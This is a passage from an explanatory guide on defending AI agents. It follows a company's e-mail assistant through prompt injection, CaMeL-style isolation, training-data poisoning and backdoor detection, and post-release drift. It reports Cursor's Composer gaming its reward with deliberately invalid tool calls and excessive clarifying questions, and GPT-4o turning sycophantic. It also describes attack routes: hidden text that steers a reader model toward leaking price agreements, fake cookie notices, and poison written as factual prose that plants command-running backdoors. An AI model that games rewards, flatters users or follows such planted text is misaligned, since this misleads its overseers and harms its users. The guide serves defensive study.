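Those four are unlikely to be the limit. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks, using standard prompts that did not take PIPETTE into account. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to a different retrained model, they broke it almost every time.

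Retraining needs examples of the attack, which is one reason backdoors are harder to remove. It also changes the whole model, so testers have to repeat every test, including those for ordinary tasks and for attacks that the old version resisted. They should keep some attack techniques out of the training data, because otherwise the test may only measure what the model has memorised. Ruth's company uses another firm's model and has to rely on that firm's tests. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

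### Limits outside the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

One approach is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. If Ruth asks for a summary of her inbox, the agent needs to read mail but not to send it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend replacing general tools with narrow ones. The standard command for finding files, for example, can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent should get a version that only searches.

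Progent automates least privilege. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), it generates a policy from the user's request and enforces that policy on later tool calls. Predicting what a long task will need is difficult. On AgentDyn, Progent cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 53.3% to 6.7%. Li and colleagues found that mistakes in the policy accumulated during a task until it blocked almost every useful tool.

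Another limit is to ask Ruth to approve each outgoing message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader may miss data that an attacker has hidden in characters the screen doesn't display.

They also describe six designs that restrict the agent more tightly:

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the assistant can't read mail for the user |
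| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model writes |
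| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

### A hostile e-mail under CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) implements "code, then execute". It separates control flow (which tools the agent calls, and in what order) from the untrusted data the agent handles.

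Suppose Ruth selects an e-mail and asks the assistant to answer the supplier's question. The planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but not the e-mail. It might write this program:

```
message  = open_selected_email()
topic    = reader("Which document is this about?", message)
document = search_documents(topic)
answer   = reader("Answer the question", message, document)
send_email(to=message.sender, body=answer)
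```

The `reader` is a second model with no tools. Suppose the e-mail really comes from a stranger, and its hidden text tells the assistant to forward the price agreements to another address and delete the evidence. The hidden text may completely manipulate the `reader`'s output, but the `reader` can only return text. The program contains no code that deletes anything or sends e-mail to another address, so the attack fails.

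A cleverer stranger would get the price agreements while the assistant followed its program exactly. In hidden text, he would tell the reader that the e-mail is about those agreements. The search would then fetch them, the reader would copy them into the answer, and the program's last line would send him the answer.

CaMeL needs its other protection here: the interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it. The answer depends on the price agreements, which only the purchasing staff may read, so a rule on `send_email` can block the message. A real supplier asking about its own contract would get a reply if the company has recorded the supplier as someone who may read that contract. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of this kind as an example of a CaMeL policy.

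Someone must write these rules and keep the lists of readers up to date. Related designs work differently. According to *PACE* (2026), FIDES labels data by confidentiality and integrity, while RTBAS asks the user when its automatic checks can't determine whether an action is safe. False bank details in a summary for Ruth would still get past all these rules.

### What CaMeL costs and which attacks remain

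Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on multi-step professional tasks shared by several agents. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Models that plan better seem to cope better with the restrictions. But the researchers did not turn on any rules about data, and rules like the one that protects the price agreements would probably also block some legitimate work.

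CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn with any of four models. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a shop's request for a one-time code. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, which helps to explain why CaMeL does so much better there. The result for Ruth's company will depend on the tasks it gives the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an e-mail assistant's sequence of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. The same is true of answering a question from a contract, but not of an open-ended request such as "Do whatever this customer needs".

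Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a harder time, because the planner has to anticipate screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Given five attempts at each task, the protected agent completed 57% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With one attempt, it completed 28%.

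Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit the branches. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the reading model reported it as real and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking another model to check, but neither method was reliable. A plan for Ruth's assistant that included "if the supplier has new bank details, update the record" would be open to the same kind of attack.

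Another weakness appears when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents separately with CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent fetched the data, another summarised it, and a third was asked to send the summary to a colleague. The summary was part of the request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent also sent the data to an outside address. When the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, and the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

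### Testing the limits with conventional methods

The interpreter and its rules are ordinary code, so conventional tests work on them. A tester can use a form of fuzzing, replacing the reading model with a short script that returns whatever the tester chooses, such as "price agreements" as the topic, a piece of web code, or thousands of generated strings. A program then checks that no confidential document is sent to an address that isn't allowed to receive it.

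The script behaves like a model that an attacker controls completely, so the tester doesn't have to find a wording that deceives the model. The same input always gives the same result. If a document leaks, a developer can find the faulty rule, patch it and keep the test.

Some of these limits can even be proved mathematically. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has a theorem that applies to a CaMeL-style agent. It shows that changing data the software labels as untrusted cannot affect any value the software accepts as trusted. The theorem assumes the labels are correct. A developer who forgot to label calendar invitations as untrusted would break the protection, but a code reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the omission.

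The company can't use these tests to check whether its rules are the right ones or whether the assistant's answers are true. It still needs simulated attacks for that. Ruth could reasonably use a fixed plan for any job that sends something outside the company, and a more flexible assistant that can't send anything for jobs that only produce a summary for her.

### Making repairs last

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when repeated testing and repair will eventually protect a system. They require testing to keep finding the attacks that still work, the defender to repair what testing finds, and later changes to preserve the repairs.

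Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, and each unrepaired one has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of discovery in every round of testing. An attack then survives $t$ rounds with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Adding up the probabilities for all the attacks gives

$$P(\text{some attack remains}) \le N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, it takes nearly 1,000 rounds to bring this bound below 5%.

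Testing and repair finish much faster when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. If the team finds one of the 1,000 attacks at random each round and repairs only that one, finishing takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 20 equal families and each repair covers a family, it takes about 72 rounds. This is a good reason to look for new techniques, as PIPETTE does, and not just new wordings.

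Real systems often fail to meet these requirements. An automated attacker that keeps repeating one trick may never find the others. A repair can appear to work by chance. By the 3/*n* rule, an attack must fail in about 300 runs, without succeeding once, to show that it now works less than 1% of the time. Further training can also weaken a model's existing protection.

The list of possible attacks grows as models accept longer inputs and companies add tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that when the list keeps growing, a defender can eventually stop each attack and still always be vulnerable to another.

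The "Stackelberg" in the title refers to a game in which one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. He gives up when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}$$

where $m$ is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, $\mu$ is the rate at which it ends a successful attack, $v$ is what the attacker gains per unit of time, $r$ is how productive his search is and $c$ is what the search costs him. The defender can therefore deter him by finding weaknesses sooner, by ending attacks sooner or by some of both. Majumdar and Chavan chose illustrative numbers for their simulations, so the model can't tell a company how much to spend. It also suits an attacker who wants to read Ruth's mail for months better than one who wants the price agreements, since a quick repair won't get them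 back.

To preserve repairs, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of attacks and a set of harmless messages. Each new version of a filter must block every attack and let every harmless message through, so a filter that blocks everything will fail. Because the assistant's output varies, the company would have to run each of its test cases many times and set a maximum failure rate. A rule in ordinary code is easier to preserve. If the mail software blocks price agreements from being sent outside the company, it will still do so after the supplier retrains the model, until someone changes the rule.

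## Checking for poisoned training data

The attacks described so far reach an assistant through text it reads while working. An attacker can also start earlier, by planting text in the model's training data. If this works, the attack is already in the weights when Ruth's company receives the model.

### How hostile text gets in

Much pretraining data comes from the public web, so an attacker can contribute to it by publishing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under somebody else's web page would end up in a training set. The page must accept comments, the software that extracts text must keep the comment, and the developer's filters must keep the page:

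$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set has to try nearly 200,000 pages, which automated posting software can manage. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, and used one public set of filters, so the rate for a commercial developer may be quite different. Websites that block automated posting would lower the rate.

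The same method ruled out online advertisements as another route, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load, so their text almost never reaches the training data. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. In the simulation, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims written as ordinary prose.

Fine-tuning data is usually private, so the attacker has to be a contractor, an annotator or a dataset supplier. If Ruth's company fine-tuned a model on its old correspondence, poisoning would be easier, because everyone who had ever emailed the company would have written some of the training data.

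A few dozen poisoned examples in fine-tuning data can be enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added an arbitrary word to some harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure". None of the answers in the training data contained anything harmful. After fine-tuning, Llama models given new harmful requests with that word often wrote "Sure" and then complied, while GPT-3.5 tended to write "Sure" and stop. The effect levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000.

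A model learns a backdoor through its ordinary training to predict the next token. If several documents contain the same trigger followed by the same kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the trigger. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to correct the association. This probably explains why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the data.

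### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The other half were smaller models trained on half or double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

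The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Its effect was measured by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and 250 documents produced increases of more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

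A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it wouldn't leak Ruth's price agreements. It is also easy for a model to learn, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

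### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, training it to imitate good answers, prefer safe ones and complete command-line tasks for rewards.

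One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, such as in a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. That trigger looks ordinary and can appear in the victim's own request, so the attacker doesn't need to send anything.

The table shows how often the agents issued the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs. In the columns for 32 tries, a prompt counts if at least one try produced the command.

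| Model size | Ordinary trigger, one try | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The averages combine runs with very different results. With 32 tries, the ordinary trigger's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents. The rare trigger's successes were also concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, a success rate of 1.8% per try would have meant at least one success in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts, instead of 10.5%. On the prompts where the rare trigger ever worked, it worked roughly one time in six.

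The backdoor remained after post-training on clean data. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, its average success rate over 32 tries was 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format the agent uses. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the danger.

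The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. Some imitated conversations in which an agent met the trigger and issued the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact, for example in what looked like a technical manual or a changelog. Stating it as a fact was much more effective. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Documents of this kind are harder to filter out because they read like normal technical prose.

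### Comparing the two studies

Hu and colleagues used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens, spread over roughly 500,000 short documents.

One of the smaller doses tested was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. At that dose, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger in 32 tries. Souly and colleagues used a similar number of poisoned tokens, so a little of the effect may survive at that level. But this result comes from a single training run, and in a run with 20 times as much poison the rate was only 0.8%.

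With 250 documents, none of the agents issued the command. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the documents in this test were much shorter and came to only about 50,000 tokens. Even so, nobody should quote 250 as the number of documents needed to create a backdoor that runs commands.

As a rough estimate from Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the training data through comments, and about two million to get 2,500 in. Comments also suit long documents poorly, since the simulated comments averaged under 40 words. An attacker with his own websites might do better. Anthropic, which took part in both poisoning studies, argues that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their pages into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

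Neither study shows what would happen to a frontier model, which has far more than 13 billion parameters and is trained on trillions of tokens. If the amount of poison needed stays constant as the training set grows, attacking such a model could take little effort. If it has to be 0.1% of the data, an attacker would need 10 billion tokens to poison a training set of 10 trillion. Hu and colleagues' main experiment can't show which is true, because every model in it was trained on the same amount of text.

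They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in their tests. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, with no trigger. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the bias in the smallest model and under 15% in the largest. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a trigger that the clean data never contains, but no experiment has tested that explanation directly. Developers of frontier models also do much more post-training than either group did, and often train on high-quality data beforehand.

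### Why more ordinary tests don't help

Hu and colleagues' poisoned models looked normal. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they were about as good as the clean model at ordinary command-line tasks and never issued the attacker's command on them. On harder checks, which reused the rare-trigger tasks without the trigger, they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples.

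Backdoors added by fine-tuning can be just as hard to notice. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents that leak a user's stored data when a request contains a certain combination of everyday words. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, while scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of ordinary tests would set off a backdoor if the model had one. A poisoned model passes $n$ tests with probability $(1-q)^n$, and a model without the backdoor always passes. A run of clean results therefore changes the odds that the model is poisoned as follows:

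$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a million, 10,000 passes multiply the odds by 0.99. A company that started with a 1% suspicion would still have a suspicion of about 0.99%.

Testers can do better by choosing inputs that are likely to contain the trigger. A backdoor aimed at Ruth's company might respond to its name, its web address or the way it labels its folders. Test data often replaces these with invented names, which would hide such a backdoor. If the tester uses the real names, and the trigger works on half of all tries, as it did in Hu and colleagues' largest model, a handful of tests should expose it. This takes almost no effort, but it won't find a backdoor triggered by a random string that only the attacker knows.

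### Checking the data

The developer has the best chance of stopping poisoned data before training. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders have added. They give no error rates for these measures.

A filter mostly forces the attacker to plant more documents. If he needs $n$ documents in the training set and the filter catches a share $r$ of those he plants, he has to get $n/(1-r)$ past the other obstacles. Catching 60% of 250 gibberish documents would leave 100, too few to work in Souly and colleagues' tests, but the attacker could plant 625 instead. A filter that caught 99% would force him to plant 25,000. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can reach that level against poison written as ordinary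 prose.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to read at least in part. A filter that looks for harmful answers would miss Tan and colleagues' poison, but a reviewer might well wonder why 50 dangerous questions all had the answer "Sure". Ruth's company could also train only on messages its own staff wrote, after removing any text quoted from outsiders.

A company should record the provenance of its training data, meaning where each example came from and who could change it. If it later discovers that a supplier's account was hacked, it can use these records to identify which examples are suspect and which models were trained on them. A digital signature on the dataset can show that nobody has altered it since the review.

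Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect them afterwards. This helps developers who keep the training data, but not people who only download the finished model.

### Searching a model for its trigger

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years researching how to find backdoors in finished models. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that working backwards from a model to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. But it describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

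The researchers also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses by accident. For instance, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them. So a positive result from a detector doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model.

A scanner from Microsoft reduces the search by getting the model to reveal some of its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that if they gave a backdoored model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the phrases that keep recurring. It then places each candidate phrase $x$ in front of ordinary questions and calculates a score:

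$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The Greek letters are weights that set how much each part counts. The first part is low when the model processes the phrase almost separately from the question. The second is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and the third when the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner tests whether any of the ten phrases with the lowest scores changes what the model does.

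The method found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. It detected 83% of backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, both earlier methods.

These results are good, but the backdoors tested all came from fine-tuning and had fixed phrases as triggers. A backdoor from pretraining, such as Hu and colleagues', might not leak so readily, since the poison is a tiny part of a much larger body of text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several, and notes that it needs the model's files.

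Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs related to Harry Potter, so a search that depends on leaked text would have had little evidence to use. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity. Even though they already knew what the backdoor did, they succeeded only with simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

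### Comparing a model with a trusted one

If a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted one, a tester can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements were almost useless, because every fine-tuned version of a model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compared each token's score $s(t)$ with its average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ in a few clean fine-tuned versions:

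$$z(t) = \frac{s(t)-\mu(t)}{\sigma(t)}$$

The token with the highest $z$ is the best candidate. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. A related detection score, adjusted for the overall size of the changes, flagged none of six clean models.

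An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for showing this pattern, the method stopped finding the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. Weight-based detection can also become less accurate on larger models. Khilar cites a different detector whose accuracy fell from perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

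Mathematicians have also proved that, for some kinds of neural network, someone who builds the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Khilar points out that these proofs don't cover an attacker who can only plant training data. A company that downloads weights from an unknown publisher may face an attacker who built the weights directly.

### Watching for the trigger while the model runs

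Other methods detect poisoning only when someone uses the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, then looks for inputs that produce unusual activity along them. According to Khilar, this method flagged 56% to 100% of prompts with a trigger, depending on the model, and at most 1% of prompts without one.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.987 to 0.992 for its detector on Llama 3.1 8B with a simple trigger. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Some older detectors also did well on the simple trigger, but performed close to chance when the trigger was a biography suggesting the user was a software engineer.

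*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a second, smaller model to predict what the main model will write. The two usually agree, but a small model without the backdoor can't predict the attacker's output. In the main tests, at most 0.3% of triggered requests passed as normal. The method can fail if the small model has learned the same backdoor, which is a realistic risk when both models come from one developer. It also raises false alarms, mostly on short answers.

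Even a low false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If Ruth's assistant handles 1,000 messages a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review ten messages a day, perhaps for years, before a real trigger arrives. Running the detector only when the assistant is about to send something outside the company would reduce this burden.

### Removing a backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on attacks made them harder to detect. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a more promising method, which reduced the attack success rate from 95–99% to under 1% while the model still wrote normally. The tests covered several kinds of trigger, including misspellings and repeated words.

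The researchers could measure that improvement because they had planted the triggers themselves. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that removal worked, and Reese and colleagues warn that some of the weakness may remain. If the company finds a backdoor in a model it downloaded, it should probably use a different one. A developer can return to a checkpoint from before the poisoned data was introduced and train again without that data, provided the provenance records show when it was introduced.

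### What a buyer can check

The available checks depend on what the buyer can get hold of:

| What the buyer has | Checks it can make |
|---|---|
| Access through the supplier's service | Tests with the company's real names and file paths; searches that use only the model's answers; comparison with another supplier's model; limits on actions |
| The model's weights | All of these, plus Microsoft's scanner and monitoring of internal activity |
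| The weights and the trusted model they came from | All of these, plus comparison of the weights |
| The fine-tuning data as well | All of these, plus review of the examples and their provenance |

Ruth's company is probably in the first row. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a search that needs only the model's answers. The tester feeds each answer back to the model as its next input, in the hope that one of the answers will contain the trigger. The search found triggers in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and raised false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones.

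Those rates varied between models, and both false alarms came from Llama 3.2. If the rates were the same for every model, a tester would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a backdoor, and about one clean model in five would produce a false alarm over that many rounds. The tests used fine-tuned open models, so a clean result on a large commercial model would be weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

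Running a second supplier's model on the same requests may be more useful for important actions. If one model proposes downloading a program and the other doesn't, a person can review the request before anything happens. This comparison fails if both developers collected the same poisoned pages for training.

The company depends on its supplier for everything else. It can ask how the supplier filters text that anyone could have written, whether the supplier scans each new version for backdoors, and what the scanner's error rates are on models of that size. A supplier cannot answer these questions with benchmark scores alone.

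Hu and colleagues regard limits on what the agent can do as the most practical defence, because an attack with any trigger eventually needs a harmful action. But some of the limits described earlier depend on a trustworthy model. CaMeL keeps outside text away from its planning model, but an ordinary trigger could be in Ruth's own request, which the planner reads. The planner might then write a harmful program, although rules in ordinary code about which programs may run and where documents may go would still apply.

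## How deployed systems change and how attackers can use it

Ruth's assistant will probably behave differently six months after the company tests it. Many deployed models keep the same weights between updates, although people often explain changes in behavior by saying that the model learns a little from every conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over about a year. Each involved new post-training, and OpenAI tests a new version before deciding whether to launch it. Anything a user typed between updates could affect the weights only if OpenAI later trained on it.

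If a user asks an assistant for shorter replies on Monday and still gets them on Tuesday, the software has probably saved a note and added it to the same model's input. Fixed weights let testers repeat a test on the same checkpoint for as long as the provider keeps it available. But a new note, document or tool can change what the assistant does without changing the model's version number.

The table lists the ways an assistant like Ruth's can change after release. The operator is the company that runs it.

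| What changes | How fast | Who can influence it | Does the operator find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's model version | Every few months, or in one case every few hours | The provider, and users if it trains on their feedback | Not always |
| System prompt | Within hours | The developer or provider; in some agents, anyone who can get the agent to rewrite its own instructions | Only about its own edits, unless it logs the agent's |
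| Memory | After any conversation | The user, and anyone whose text the assistant reads | Rarely, unless someone looks through the saved notes |
| Retrieved documents | When someone edits a file and the index updates | Staff, and outsiders who share a folder | Only if it logs changes to the index |
| Tools that fetch their latest version | Each time the agent starts | The publisher | Only if it compares versions |
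| Tools on the publisher's own machines | At any moment | The publisher, or whoever takes over its server | Usually not |
| Weights that update during a conversation (experimental) | After each message | The user | It knows that updates happen, but not what they have done |

An attack can last much longer or shorter depending on where it enters the system. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), classes a hostile instruction in a prompt as lasting one session. Poison in a document index or in memory lasts as long as the entry that contains it, and a compromised supplier can keep delivering an attack through updates.

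Some agents can edit their own instructions, so a developer who writes the system prompt may not control what it later contains. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 researchers to attack a group of agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives the model several files on every turn, including its operating instructions and notes about its owner. An agent could rewrite all of these files during a conversation. Anyone who persuaded an agent to rewrite its instructions would change them for every later conversation, and a developer who reviewed only his own edits would miss the change. An operator can prevent this by making the instructions read-only with an ordinary file permission, but the agent would then adapt less.

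### Learning from users

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Ingram (2016) described Tay as an experiment in real-time machine learning in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*. Trolls got Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

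The website's promise would fit a system that retrained on its conversations or one that merely saved users' phrases, so Tay is weak evidence of how weights change. The security problem is the same in both cases, because anyone on Twitter could influence what Tay learned. If Tay really learned in real time, testers also had no chance to check the result before the public saw it.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tests each update to its coding model, Composer, before releasing it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains the model on its users' behaviour. Each cycle takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and penalties, which it uses to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint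 through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Even this is a series of separate checkpoints, so testers can still examine any one of them. But if a penetration test takes a week, Cursor could release 33 newer checkpoints before the testers finish their report.

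Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model made an invalid tool request. Suppose Composer gained one point for a success, lost one for a failure, and had a 30% chance of succeeding at some task. Trying would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a deliberately invalid request would score zero. Training therefore favoured invalid requests on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

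The other trick was harder to spot because it looked like good behavior. Composer lost points for bad edits but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the rate of edits would have collapsed without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. A test that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline like this. If each checkpoint made edits 0.5% rarer, edits would fall by about 15% in a week.

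Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will object. This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice, but much less so for security, since a user may happily keep working code that contains a vulnerability, and the model will then earn a reward for it.

An attacker could also open many accounts and give misleading feedback. The large batches would dilute the attacker's influence, though it isn't clear by how much. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, but their models were trained to predict text, not with rewards based on people's reactions.

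### An update that passed its tests

A model can also get worse without an attacker. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

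The combined model also scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to back them up, and it decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the new reward. A model trained to please users will tend to get good ratings in such a trial.

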